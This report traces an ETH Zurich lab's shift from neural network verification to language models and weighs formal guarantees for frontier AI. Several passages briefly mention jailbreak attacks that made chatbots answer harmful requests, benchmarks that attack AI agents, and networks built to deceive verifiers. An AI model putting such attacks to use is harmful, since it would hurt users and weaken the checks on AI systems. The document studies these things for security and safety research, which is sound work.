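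Vechev did not seem to be planning a move to large language models when BIGCODE ended. His group was combining statistical models with symbolic search, an older technique that looks for solutions by applying explicit rules. In March 2021, an interviewer for the European Research Council's *Building the next generation AI systems* asked him whether this approach could still compete with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He answered that it was "significantly superior to what GPT-3 can achieve" and would remain so unless GPT-3's approach changed. He said such models "completely fail" at tasks that require abstraction and reasoning. In December 2022, the lab released LMQL, a language for programming large language models.

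### A grant for certification

Vechev's second ERC award was a Consolidator Grant for *SafeAI: Certified Safe, Fair and Robust Artificial Intelligence*. SwissCore's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2021 and Switzerland* reports that the ERC announced the results on 17 March 2022 and chose 313 researchers from 2,652 proposals. Vechev told The Recursive, a technology news site, that the project would develop new ways to certify machine learning models and to train models that are easy to certify, and would study the underlying theory. He expected it to last five years.

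The money came from Switzerland because talks between the Swiss government and the EU had broken down after the call for proposals closed. Swiss institutions were no longer eligible, according to a footnote in the European Research Council's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2021 List of Principal Investigators* (2022). Winners could keep the European money only by moving to an institution in an eligible country, but those who stayed could get the equivalent from the Swiss government. Vechev stayed, and SERI (2022), the Swiss state secretariat for research, lists 2,206,600 Swiss francs for SafeAI. Four other winners received the same amount, so it is probably the equivalent of a standard €2 million.

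The grant averages about 440,000 francs a year over five years, enough for several doctoral students. Vechev must have applied by 2021, when the lab's verification preprints peaked. Their number fell in 2022, the year he won the grant, and never recovered. A shortage of money for certification is therefore unlikely to explain the decline.

### What the certification grant paid for

The table lists the funders named in the acknowledgements of six of the lab's papers on language models.

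| Paper | First version | Funders named |
|---|---|---|
| LMQL | 2022 | SERI, for the ERC Consolidator Grant |
| SVEN | 2023 | none |
| *Beyond Memorization* | 2023 | SERI, for SafeAI |
| DAGER | 2024 | ELSA, SERI, Bulgaria's education ministry |
| BaxBench | 2025 | ELSA, SERI |
| AutoBaxBuilder | 2025 | ELSA, SERI |

Money awarded for certification research thus helped pay for at least two papers that don't certify any model. The LMQL paper's theorem is about the software that masks tokens, not the neural network, and *Beyond Memorization* only reports measurements.

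The link to SafeAI is less certain for the last three papers. Von Arx and colleagues, for instance, credit SERI without naming a project. SERI also funded Swiss partners in EU projects during those years, so the credit may refer to ETH Zurich's part in ELSA. The acknowledgements give no amounts, and a team might thank a funder that paid one student's salary, so the table cannot show how much of SafeAI's budget went to language models.

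SafeAI's aims were broad enough to allow some of this. Vechev had told The Recursive that he wanted mathematical guarantees "across any application domain of machine learning", which includes language. He also praised the ERC for supporting "curiosity-driven" research. In the 2021 interview, he had credited his first grant with giving his group the freedom to work on core questions over a longer period. SafeAI left the lab free to move to language models without requiring it to, and the lab also continued to publish on certified training after 2022.

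ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, fits the newer work better. According to CORDIS, this EU-funded research network connects more than 100 organisations and combines robust technical methods with legal and ethical principles. Research.fi's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, a Finnish funding record, dates it from 2022 to 2025. A benchmark that attacks AI-written web servers clearly belongs under "secure and safe AI", even without a proof. ELSA therefore made it easier to fund research on language-model security while the lab was taking up the subject, but the acknowledgements do not show that anyone chose a topic for that reason.

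### INSAIT

The Bulgarian ministry supported DAGER through INSAIT, the institute in Sofia that Vechev founded in partnership with ETH Zurich and its sister university in Lausanne, EPFL. INSAIT opened in 2022 and is part of Bulgaria's national plan for research infrastructure.

The institute's work overlaps heavily with the lab's. INSAIT's page on Vechev has 24 entries for 2023 to 2026, and two of the papers seem to appear twice. Judging by their titles, the 22 distinct papers divide as follows:

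| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Language models | 13 |
| Attacks on federated learning (other than DAGER) | 4 |
| Certified training | 2 |
| Quantum computing | 2 |
| Incentives in shared training | 1 |

The list includes DAGER, MathArena, BrokenMath, COMPL-AI and two papers on certified training, one of which is CTBench. The certified-training papers are two of the lab's six verification papers since 2024, so INSAIT also contributed to verification, the lab's older subject.

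INSAIT may have made the work on mathematics easier to staff. *The Open Proof Corpus*, a large study of proofs written by language models, has 16 authors, and checking such proofs takes many people with mathematical training. Another paper is about training a model on a new language without degrading its existing abilities, a practical problem for a country whose language is rare in training data.

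The timing suggests that INSAIT added to the lab's shift but did not start it. The page lists only one paper from 2023, and it is not about language models. The papers on language models begin in 2024, when the lab's own output on the subject was already rising rapidly. The page also lists two 2025 NeurIPS papers, one on MathArena and one on adversarial training for language models, that are missing from the dblp figures used earlier. Both would add to the count of language-model papers.

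### Six companies

The lab's research has led to six companies. The dates below are those on which each company started, as far as they are known.

| Company | Started | Business | Outcome by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCode | 2016 | finding and repairing errors in code | sold to Snyk, 2020 |
| ChainSecurity | 2017 | verifying smart contracts | sold to PwC, 2020 |
| LatticeFlow | 2020 | robust AI models, later also AI governance | not sold |
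| Invariant Labs | 2024 | security for AI agents | sold to Snyk, June 2025 |
| LogicStar | by 2025 | coding agents | not sold |
| NetFabric | unknown | AI for computer systems | not sold |

Vechev describes himself as a co-founder of the first three. Snyk bought two of the six.

**DeepCode** grew out of the results of Vechev's first European Research Council (ERC) grant. The grant was for research, although The Recursive describes it as money for launching the company. The lab had released JSNice in 2014, and Vechev told the ERC that the success of such systems encouraged his team to build something every developer could use. He compared DeepCode to Grammarly, which suggests corrections to English sentences. DeepCode analyzed billions of lines of publicly available code to learn how to find and repair mistakes in new programs.

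**ChainSecurity** developed alongside the SRI Lab's research on smart contracts. The company started in 2017, the year the lab released Securify, a tool for verifying smart contracts. The lab later released a second verifier, VerX. ChainSecurity became known for preventing a serious security problem in a planned upgrade of Ethereum, a large blockchain. PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, bought the company in 2020, and the lab's last papers on smart contracts are from 2022. The lab does not always drop a subject after the related company is sold, since it kept working on code after the sale of DeepCode.

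**LatticeFlow** also came after the research. It started two years after AI2 and raised 2.8 million US dollars at an early stage to help companies build trustworthy AI. The SRI Lab's new work on verification began to decline two years after the company started, so the professor's company did not keep his lab on robustness. LatticeFlow branched out into AI governance, and two of its founders, Bielik and Petar Tsankov, helped write COMPL-AI, the 2024 study on the EU AI Act. The lab's course already included AI regulation by 2023, so the company may not have introduced the subject.

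**Invariant Labs** grew out of LMQL. According to the company, its chief executive, Marc Fischer, and chief technology officer, Luca Beurer-Kellner, had created LMQL with Vechev. Vechev and Florian Tramèr, whose group led the work on *AgentDojo*, were advisers. The company started about two years after LMQL's release, so it was not the reason for the lab's first papers on language models unless the founders had planned it long before. It then did its own research, including work on *AgentDojo*, which makes it hard to separate the company's work from the university's.

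**LogicStar** is the company most likely to have influenced the research. Mark Niklas Müller and Veselin Raychev, two of the five researchers who tested AGENTS.md files, worked for LogicStar, according to the first page of the study by Gloaguen and colleagues. Raychev also co-wrote the BaxBench paper, and the benchmark's code is in LogicStar's public repository. Any company that makes coding agents would want to know whether AGENTS.md files help, but academics had good reason to ask too, and Gloaguen and colleagues do not say who proposed the question.

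NetFabric's chief executive, Benjamin Bichsel, wrote his doctoral thesis at the lab on programming languages for quantum computers. The lab describes the company's business as "AI for systems".

Going by the lab's brief descriptions, ChainSecurity was the only one of the six companies whose main business was formal verification, and it verified programs, not neural networks. Customers were evidently willing to pay for mathematical guarantees about smart contracts, which are short programs that control money and are hard to change once running. LatticeFlow sold robustness, which is closer to the lab's work on image classifiers, but a model can be robust without a proof that it is.

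The newer companies may have strengthened the shift from 2024. They gave researchers at the lab colleagues outside the university, practical problems to study and a possible next job. DeepCode and ChainSecurity had earlier offered similar advantages in other subjects, so commercial opportunity alone does not explain why the lab chose language models.

### Where the researchers went

Most of a university lab's research depends on doctoral students, who leave after a few years. The table lists nine people who did doctoral research at the SRI Lab, roughly in the order of the work they are known for.

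| Researcher | Work at the lab | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Veselin Raychev | machine learning on code | DeepCode, later LogicStar |
| Pavol Bielik | machine learning on code | LatticeFlow |
| Timon Gehr | verification, including AI2 | postdoctoral researcher at the lab |
| Gagandeep Singh | verification, including DeepPoly | professor at the University of Illinois |
| Benjamin Bichsel | quantum programming | postdoctoral researcher at the lab, then NetFabric |
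| Marc Fischer | certification, then LMQL | Invariant Labs |
| Luca Beurer-Kellner | LMQL | Invariant Labs |
| Mark Niklas Müller | certified training, then tests of coding agents | LogicStar |
| Jingxuan He | finding bugs in code, then SVEN | researcher at Berkeley |

Some of these positions were not the person's first job after the doctorate. Six of the nine went to companies that came out of the lab, and the other three stayed in research. Their subjects often changed. Facebook Research gave Bielik a fellowship in 2017 and described his topic as probabilistic learning from large collections of code, but he later co-founded a company for robust AI. Raychev's subject changed less. His doctoral work on code won an honourable mention for the dissertation award of the ACM, the main international society for computing, and years later he was still working on tools for programmers.

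Four of the nine had worked on verifying neural networks, but only Singh went on to build a research group around it. Gehr stayed at the lab, but his recent papers listed by INSAIT are about quantum computing and about training data for mathematical reasoning. Fischer and Müller went to companies that work with language models. The lab would have needed new people to continue verification on the same scale.

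Fischer changed subject before he changed jobs. The SRI Lab lists two of his papers from 2020, one on certifying classifiers against rotated and shifted images and the other on certifying fairness. He then helped create LMQL while still at the lab, and Invariant Labs came later. Jingxuan He also changed subject at the lab, working on SVEN before he left. The departure of verification researchers therefore explains only part of the lab's move to language models.

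These nine careers are also easier to trace than most, because companies and prizes leave public records. The table leaves out graduates who took ordinary jobs at a bank or a large technology company, so the share who joined spin-offs, two thirds, is probably much higher than among all the lab's graduates.

For the same reason, the table is poor evidence of what employers wanted. Snyk's purchases show that a security company was willing to pay for a code-checking tool in 2020 and for a tool that protects agents in 2025. Finding out whether a doctorate in verification had become less valuable than one in language models would require comparing job advertisements, salaries or job offers for both kinds of graduates. Even a large difference would only show that students had an incentive to switch. Fischer and Beurer-Kellner built LMQL before they had a company, and only they can say whether they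 already had one in mind.

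## Research taste, and what other verification groups did

Research taste is a researcher's sense of which problems are worth years of work. Two people can read the same disappointing results and disagree about whether the subject is exhausted or there is a next problem to solve. Taste is hard to test as an explanation, since one can attribute almost any decision to it afterwards. Two ways to test it are to look for a pattern in a person's earlier choices and to compare people with similar training and results who chose differently.

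### Earlier changes of subject

The SRI Lab's news archive goes back to 2012. Few entries have dates, but the conferences and software releases they mention make it possible to put the lab's subjects in order:

- From 2012: program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a stated requirement, and concurrency, which concerns programs whose parts run at the same time. The group won an award in 2013 for detecting races, faults in which the result depends on which part happens to run first.
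- From 2014: machine learning for code, with JSNice as the first widely used tool.
- 2016: a solver for probabilistic programs and the analysis of software that configures computer networks.
- 2017: smart contracts.
- 2018: neural network verification.
- 2020: quantum programming, with the language Silq.

The group thus took up a new subject about every two years, so another change around 2022 would have been a reasonable guess even if verification had been going well. Most of these subjects also involved a new kind of program to analyse or write. LMQL fits this pattern because it treats a prompt as a program, but the privacy attacks and the mathematics tests do not.

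The move to language models was unusually large. The lab had worked on earlier subjects side by side, and even verification never accounted for more than half of Vechev's papers. Language models passed half in 2024. The lab's history makes a change of subject unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why this one displaced so much other work.

Vechev's descriptions of his own interests have not been a good guide to his later work. In January 2017, in *Machine Learning and Programming Languages*, he listed his interests as program analysis, program synthesis, machine learning for programming languages, and concurrency. The AI2 neural network verifier appeared 16 months later.

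### What Vechev and his colleagues have said

In *Can Programming Languages Research impact Deep Learning 2.0?*, presented at a leading programming languages conference in January 2020, Vechev listed problems with deep learning. Networks needed too much labelled data, could not use background knowledge, and coped badly with unfamiliar inputs. He also cited a "lack of safety guarantees", which was only one item on the list, although the lab was then best known for its work on such guarantees.

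In a 2021 interview with the European Research Council, he dismissed GPT-3. LMQL resembles the mix of symbolic search and statistical models that he preferred, because it places explicit rules around a statistical model. He may have started working on language models' weaknesses without changing his mind about the models, although he has not said so. In the same interview, he named safety, robustness and fairness as areas where Europe could lead, and all three apply to language models as well as to image classifiers.

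The Recursive's June 2022 podcast *Why you need to embrace chaos with prof. Martin Vechev from INSAIT?* comes closest to a statement about research taste. According to its description, Martin Vechev explains why defining a problem matters more in research than solving it. Someone with that view might prefer a young field to one with standard benchmarks and an annual contest. However, the description is about research in general and does not mention language models.

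One of his doctoral students came closer to giving a technical reason. In January 2023, Mark Niklas Müller and four other organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual contest between verifiers, reviewed its history in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023). The review's list of remaining problems includes the exponential complexity of branch and bound and the "severely degraded standard accuracy" of networks trained to be provable. Müller later worked on tests of coding agents, but the review presents these problems as challenges for the field, not as reasons to leave it, and describes interest in the field as growing.

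Nobody at the lab seems to have explained publicly why it chose language models. In their papers, the researchers explain why each problem matters, but not why they gave up another problem to work on it.

### The verification competition

The lab's verifier ERAN competed in the first VNN-COMP in 2020, which did not rank entrants, and tied for third among 12 teams in 2021. Its successor, MN-BaB, came second of 11 in 2022. The lab has not entered since.

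The table combines these results with those in four later reports: Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*; Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*; Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; and Ladner and colleagues' 2026 report. Huan Zhang's team enters α,β-CROWN, and Guy Katz's team enters Marabou.

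| Year | Teams | SRI Lab | Zhang's team | Katz's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | unranked | – | – |
| 2021 | 12 | 3rd (tied) | 1st | 5th |
| 2022 | 11 | 2nd | 1st | 7th |
| 2023 | 7 | – | 1st | 2nd |
| 2024 | 8 | – | 1st | 3rd |
| 2025 | 8 (one withdrew) | – | 1st | – |
| 2026 | 11 | – | 1st | – |

The lab's involvement in the competition stopped abruptly after 2022. That year it also paid for the cloud computing that other teams used to test their tools, and Müller was joint first author of the official report, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). None of the reports since then has an author from ETH Zurich.

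A team can leave the contest and continue working on verification. Katz's team has been absent since 2025, but Katz still works on the subject. To do well, a team has to support many kinds of network, and the organisers suspected that this effort put some teams off. The lab's methods stayed in use after it left. For 2023, the developers of nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, added a way of computing bounds that they compared to DeepPoly.

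### Groups that kept verification

Gagandeep Singh's new group in Illinois is the closest comparison. Singh helped build DeepPoly and ERAN at ETH Zurich before finishing a doctorate there in 2020. According to the news list on Singh's website, the group won a US National Science Foundation award in February 2023 for work on incremental neural network verifiers and published a paper on the subject that year.

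Language models first appear on the list in November 2023, with an Amazon grant for verifying their fairness. An attack on the safety training of open models followed in December. In 2024 the group released a tool that makes models follow a grammar when they write code, and a method for certifying bias in their answers. In June 2025 it announced new work on certified training, attacks on agents, and a method for constraining diffusion language models.

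Singh took up language models at about the time of the SRI Lab's surge and chose several of the same topics, but continued to work on verification. The reason given on the website sounds like taste. Singh wants systems with "formal guarantees" and contrasts principled methods with ones whose only merit is that "IT WORKS". The group's statistical certificates for language models also reflect this preference.

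Huan Zhang has stayed even more clearly focused on verification. An award certificate from VNN-COMP (2021) lists Zhang, then at Carnegie Mellon University, first among the creators of α,β-CROWN. The team, which Zhang now advises from Illinois, has won every contest since. It extended the method in 2023 to networks with more general operations than ReLU, and in 2025 added a way to discard parts of the search early.

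In a *Community Perspective* interview for AI2050, a research funding programme, Zhang says verifiers can already handle networks with millions of neurons, which is enough for many uses in robotics, control, medicine and aerospace. A carmaker, for instance, could verify a network before installing it. Control networks are often much smaller than chatbots, and engineers can state some of their requirements as ranges of numbers. Researchers who care about such systems therefore have less reason to leave verification over its failure on chatbots.

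Zhang has also worked on language models. *Formal and Empirical Robustness of Control Systems and LLMs* (Hsieh, 2025) presents a project with Zhang and Kai-Wei Chang that includes both the verifier and work on jailbreaks. The formal part covers neural networks in general and control systems, while the language-model part includes attacks and defences.

Guy Katz, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published the verifier Reluplex in 2017 and its successor Marabou in 2019. In January 2025, he and ten co-authors still saw plenty to do in verification. They argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) that researchers have concentrated on faster algorithms and neglected the languages in which people write specifications. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines in the contest's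 format. That format could also refer to only one network at a time, so people could not use it directly to state that two networks agree.

These problems suit experts in programming languages, the SRI Lab's original field, and some have proved solvable. By the 2026 contest, the format had a new version with a formal grammar and support for several networks. The lab therefore still had verification problems that suited its skills.

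### Researchers who moved

Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon was on the winning team with Zhang in 2021. According to SCAI's conference biography, *Zico KOLTER*, his research includes the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. In summer 2023, his team published an automated attack that made chatbots answer harmful requests.

Kolter (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, opened a talk on this work with a joke about his long history with such attacks: "I thought I was finally out". If the joke is accurate, he had lost interest in the older subject before language models brought him back. He admitted that a chatbot's instructions for stealing a car were not a serious danger. He was more concerned about larger systems in which a language model processes text from strangers, which he compared to running untrusted code. Kolter (2025), in *Building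 Safe and Robust AI Systems*, gave the related reason that developers must be able to "strictly enforce desired policies" as AI becomes more powerful. In these statements he explains why the new problem matters but does not criticise certification.

Krishnamurthy Dvijotham made a similar move in industry. He co-founded the robust and verified AI team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind (2019) acknowledged that methods for checking ordinary software were very hard to adapt to networks, which might have hundreds of millions of parameters. ML Anthology's *Dvijotham, Krishnamurthy* lists several publications from 2020 on making certification faster or reducing its memory use. The abstract of a 2021 talk on the team's work, from the CNLS research centre at Los Alamos, reports proofs about networks "previously considered out of reach".

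Dvijotham later founded an AI security team at the software company ServiceNow. In 2025 he and his colleagues published DoomArena, which ServiceNow AI Research's *AI Security* describes as a framework for testing agents against changing threats. He now leads work on secure agents at Google DeepMind.

Dvijotham has not left certification completely. *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*, his page for the research training programme MATS, offers projects on scaling up provable defences and on specifying what agents must not do. He thinks the science of specification is neglected compared with work on evaluating and improving alignment. That is a reason to study which properties to prove instead of how to prove them, but he does not say it is why he moved to agents.

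### Testing the explanations

If verification had stalled, most groups would probably have left at about the same time, few new teams would have replaced them, and some of those leaving would have blamed the lack of progress. The contest does not clearly show this pattern. Only four of the 11 tools from 2022 returned in 2023, but turnover was already high, and six of the 12 teams from 2021 had missed the 2022 contest. Some people also stayed in the field after their tools disappeared, including Christopher Brix, who had created one of the missing tools and joined Zhang's team. New teams arrived as well, and turnout was back to 11 by 2026.

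The contest's networks were also growing quickly when the SRI Lab left. The largest had 0.9 million parameters in 2020 and 138 million in 2022, although networks of that size remained hard to verify when many pixels could change at once. Certified training made much less progress at large perturbation radii, so researchers who cared mainly about that problem had more reason to be discouraged. Neither Kolter nor Dvijotham gave stalled progress as a reason for changing direction.

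Technical limits may explain which methods researchers chose for language models better than they explain who moved to language models in the first place. None of the people compared here seems to have proved a large chatbot safe with the older verification methods. Singh's group turned to sampling and to rules on output, Kolter to attacks, and Dvijotham to security tests. The SRI Lab also chose attacks, tests and rules.

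Three institutions with different funders became more active on language models within about a year. Kolter's attack came out in the summer of 2023, Singh's first news about language models in November, and the SRI Lab's surge in early 2024. A local incentive, such as a grant or a company, should move only one group. A shared cause, such as the spread of chatbots, fits the timing better, though it cannot explain the SRI Lab's first language-model paper in early 2022.

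Singh's choices are consistent with his funding, since the 2023 awards supported verification first and language models second. The SRI Lab's main grant was for certification, but its work moved to other topics. Local funding incentives may therefore have helped keep Singh in verification, but they explain less well why Vechev's group did less of it.

If taste matters, people with the same skills should make different choices, and their choices should match their earlier habits. Both predictions hold. Singh and Vechev had built the same verifiers, and Zhang and Kolter had won the same contest, yet only one of each pair kept verification as a main subject. Vechev had changed subject many times, while Katz had worked on the same problem since at least 2017. But from Vechev's habits we could have predicted only that he would move at some point, not that he would choose language models.

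Career stage could also explain the same pairs. In both, the established professor moved on from verification, and the younger colleague who started a new group stayed with it. New professors may have more to gain from continuing the work they are known for, particularly if they have just won funding for it. Taste and career stage would both produce this pattern, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

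The sample is also very small. If a coin toss had decided which member of each pair moved on, the senior one would have moved on in both pairs a quarter of the time. The cases are not independent either, since the members of each pair had worked together. All five people are prominent enough to leave a public record. Researchers who gave up verification for an ordinary job, or who tried language models and went back, would be much harder to find, and including them could easily change the result.

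## What formal guarantees are worth for frontier AI

Researchers may also leave verification because they doubt that a guarantee is worth having even when they can get one. The field has debated this for years, and the debate changed in 2026, when AI models began to write very long proofs about ordinary software.

### Why proof appeals to defenders

Users run into a system's failures by accident, but attackers look for the worst one. Galois, a company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software, gives an example in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other AI models to help repair 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use such models too. If developers find 99% of a program's 500 bugs, an attacker needs only one of the remaining five.

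Attackers have also repeatedly broken defences that had passed earlier tests. The 2023 paper *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* gives this as a main reason to prove robustness. (ℓp denotes a family of distance measures, including the one used for the perturbation radius.) For the inputs a certificate covers, defenders no longer have to keep up with new attacks.

The most ambitious plan for guarantees is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024). It calls for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three things:

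- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's surroundings behave and respond to it
- a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or some comparable assurance, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, put £59 million behind the same idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up.

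Suppose an AI controls the pump of a water tank that holds 100 units. Every minute it chooses an amount u to pump in, and customers draw off an amount d that nobody can predict exactly. The world model is

next level = level + u − d, where d is between 2 and 6.

The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. The worst case is the smallest demand, so the next level is at most level + u − 2. Ordinary software can therefore sit between the AI and the pump and let an action through only if

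level + u − 2 ≤ 100.

If the level is at most 100 now, any action that passes this check will keep it at most 100, and the same argument applies to every later minute. Pumping nothing always passes, so the AI always has an allowed action. The proof works for an AI of any size, even a hostile one, because it depends only on the actions that reach the pump.

The guarantee also depends on the world model. If nobody draws any water one night, d is 0. With the level at 100, the software still lets the AI pump in 2 units, and the tank overflows. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model wrongly excluded d = 0. Dalrymple and colleagues propose over-approximating, as the lab's verifiers do with network layers. If the model lets d be anything from 0 to 6, the check becomes level + u ≤ 100, which prevents the overflow. This also lowers the amount the AI may pump by up to 2 units when the tank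 is nearly full.

The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Suppose the proof rules out an overflow in any year when the level sensor works, and engineers can show that the sensor fails in at most one year in 1,000. The chance of an overflow in any given year is then at most 0.1%.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model of the world that is only as detailed as the specification and how people use the system require. For a rule about overflow, the model needs to include little more than the water level. For a rule that nobody may come to harm, it would also have to include the quality of the water and the health of everyone who drinks it.

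### Objections to certificates

Critics of robustness certificates object that real attackers do not limit themselves to tiny changes at each pixel. The stickers that fooled a road-sign classifier, for example, were plainly visible. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* replies that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement, because nobody should use a classifier for security if invisible noise can change its answer. This is a good reply for image classifiers but a much weaker one for language models, because someone attacking an agent can write a new paragraph, which has little in common with a small change to a word's embedding.

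Cullen and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or altered, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more than they get. Suppose a classifier takes a single number and answers "safe" below 5 and "dangerous" from 5 upwards, and a verifier issues certificates with a radius of 0.3. An attacker changes a dangerous input of 5.2 to 4.6. Every number from 4.3 to 4.9 gets the answer "safe", so the verifier certifies the wrong answer. The certificate is true, but it covers only inputs within 0.3 of the altered one, and the original is 0.6 away.

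A missing certificate isn't a reliable warning of an attack either. The unaltered input 5.2 gets no certificate, because 4.9 lies within 0.3 of it and has a different label.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), published by the verification company Cryspen, recommends telling users exactly what was proved, against which specification and on what assumptions, without simplifying this for a larger audience. Users would then know what to expect from the certificate above, including that it assumes a change of at most 0.3. The rest of the system would still have to stop an attacker from making a larger change.

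A third objection is about arithmetic. Szász and colleagues (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that a proof about the exact output of a network may not hold for the output that a real machine computes. In the common 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶. This means that

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1.

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between machines. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

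These networks were built to deceive, and an ordinary one is unlikely to contain such a mechanism by accident. The danger is greatest for someone who gets a model from a stranger and relies on a certificate to show that it is harmless. In principle, verifiers can fix the problem by bounding the results for every order of addition the hardware might use, but this takes more computation.

### Harm in the physical world

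The most important objection for frontier AI concerns the world model and the specification. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world, and that nobody can describe the physical world well enough to prove that an AI will do no harm in it. For example, to prove that a biology assistant never helps anyone make a dangerous virus, engineers would have to define "helps" and predict what every reader will do with every answer.

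Over-approximation is only a partial solution. It worked for the tank because the model could be wrong about only one number, and engineers could widen that number's range. For the biology assistant, they would have to include every way information can lead to harm. A model that cautious would probably rule out most useful answers, since so much ordinary biology relates to viruses in some way.

Some supporters of formal methods have narrowed their claims accordingly. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that such methods can reduce one short-term danger, AI-driven cyberattacks, if people apply them to software that others depend on, such as banking and private messaging. It explicitly does not claim that they solve AI safety in general. Even for software, someone has to be able to write the requirement down. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) makes this point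 about TLA+, a language for describing how a system may change from one state to the next. A rule such as "at most one traffic light is ever green" is easy to express in TLA+, but Wayne warns against expecting formal methods to solve the problems of AI-written software once and for all.

Dickson's objection therefore holds for an AI that talks to the public on any subject, but not for a pump controller with one precise limit. Most of the promising work of 2026 was on programs, whose surroundings are much easier to describe than the physical world.

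### How AI came to write proofs about software

Proving properties of programs is older than neural network verification, but it has always taken a great deal of expert work. One of the best-known results is a proof that the C code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. The code has some 8,700 lines, and the proof took years of expert effort, according to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), published by the company Runtime Verification. *lf-lean*, a study by Theorem, a company that builds AI tools for verification, puts the median for landmark projects at about 2,558 verified lines per person per year.

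People write such proofs in languages like Rocq and Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that this suits language models very well. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. Nobody has to read the proof or trust the model. Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. By November 2026, the software engineer Keles thought it was hard to deny that this had happened (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*).

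The largest result came in October 2026, with Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove the absence of specified crashes in code from 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already runs such tests on these libraries. The method, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), works roughly as follows:

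1. The researchers take a fuzz test and compile it, together with the library code it uses, into instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor.
2. They turn the test into a theorem. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code).
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel checks the proof against the theorem.

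The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. A proof can cover them all if it is based on why the program works. Suppose a library copies a name from a file into a 256-byte space in memory, and the first byte of the file gives the name's length. One byte can hold at most 255, so the name always fits, whatever else is in the file. If the length took up two bytes, it could be as high as 65,535. The proof would then fail, and finding out why would reveal the bug.

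Proofs about machine code are enormous even when the argument is simple. The Russian-language news site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. It puts the project's total at about 180 million lines, while Keles puts it at a billion. People could not have written either amount, but EconoTimes reports that the project took a few weeks.

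The attempt to prove the code correct also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allocated memory. Claude wrote fixes for the bugs. If a library needed a fix, the proof can only apply to the fixed version, so users are not protected until they install it.

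### What the proofs leave out

The 239 theorems cover only particular entry points to the libraries, so other functions may still have bugs. A program that exits normally but gives the wrong answer still satisfies the theorem. Anthropic went further in one case, where Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

The theorems also assume a simplified computer with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of how Linux behaves. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries while a program runs) and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V, and with a different standard library, glibc.

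The security company Zellic and its partner V12 are working on that gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete run of one x86 program that uses glibc. On x86, even a routine that compares two pieces of text is difficult to verify. The version glibc uses on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the simpler RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The proof assumes one specific processor and no outside interference with the program. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, as long as it does nothing forbidden first. These conditions are reasonable for a first result, but someone told only that the program was "formally verified" would probably not guess them.

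A proof about crashes also falls far short of a proof of security. Google DeepMind came closer to proving security in November 2026 with its work on Signal, the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proved four properties of Signal's reference software in Lean, at the level of machine code. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after keys are stolen.

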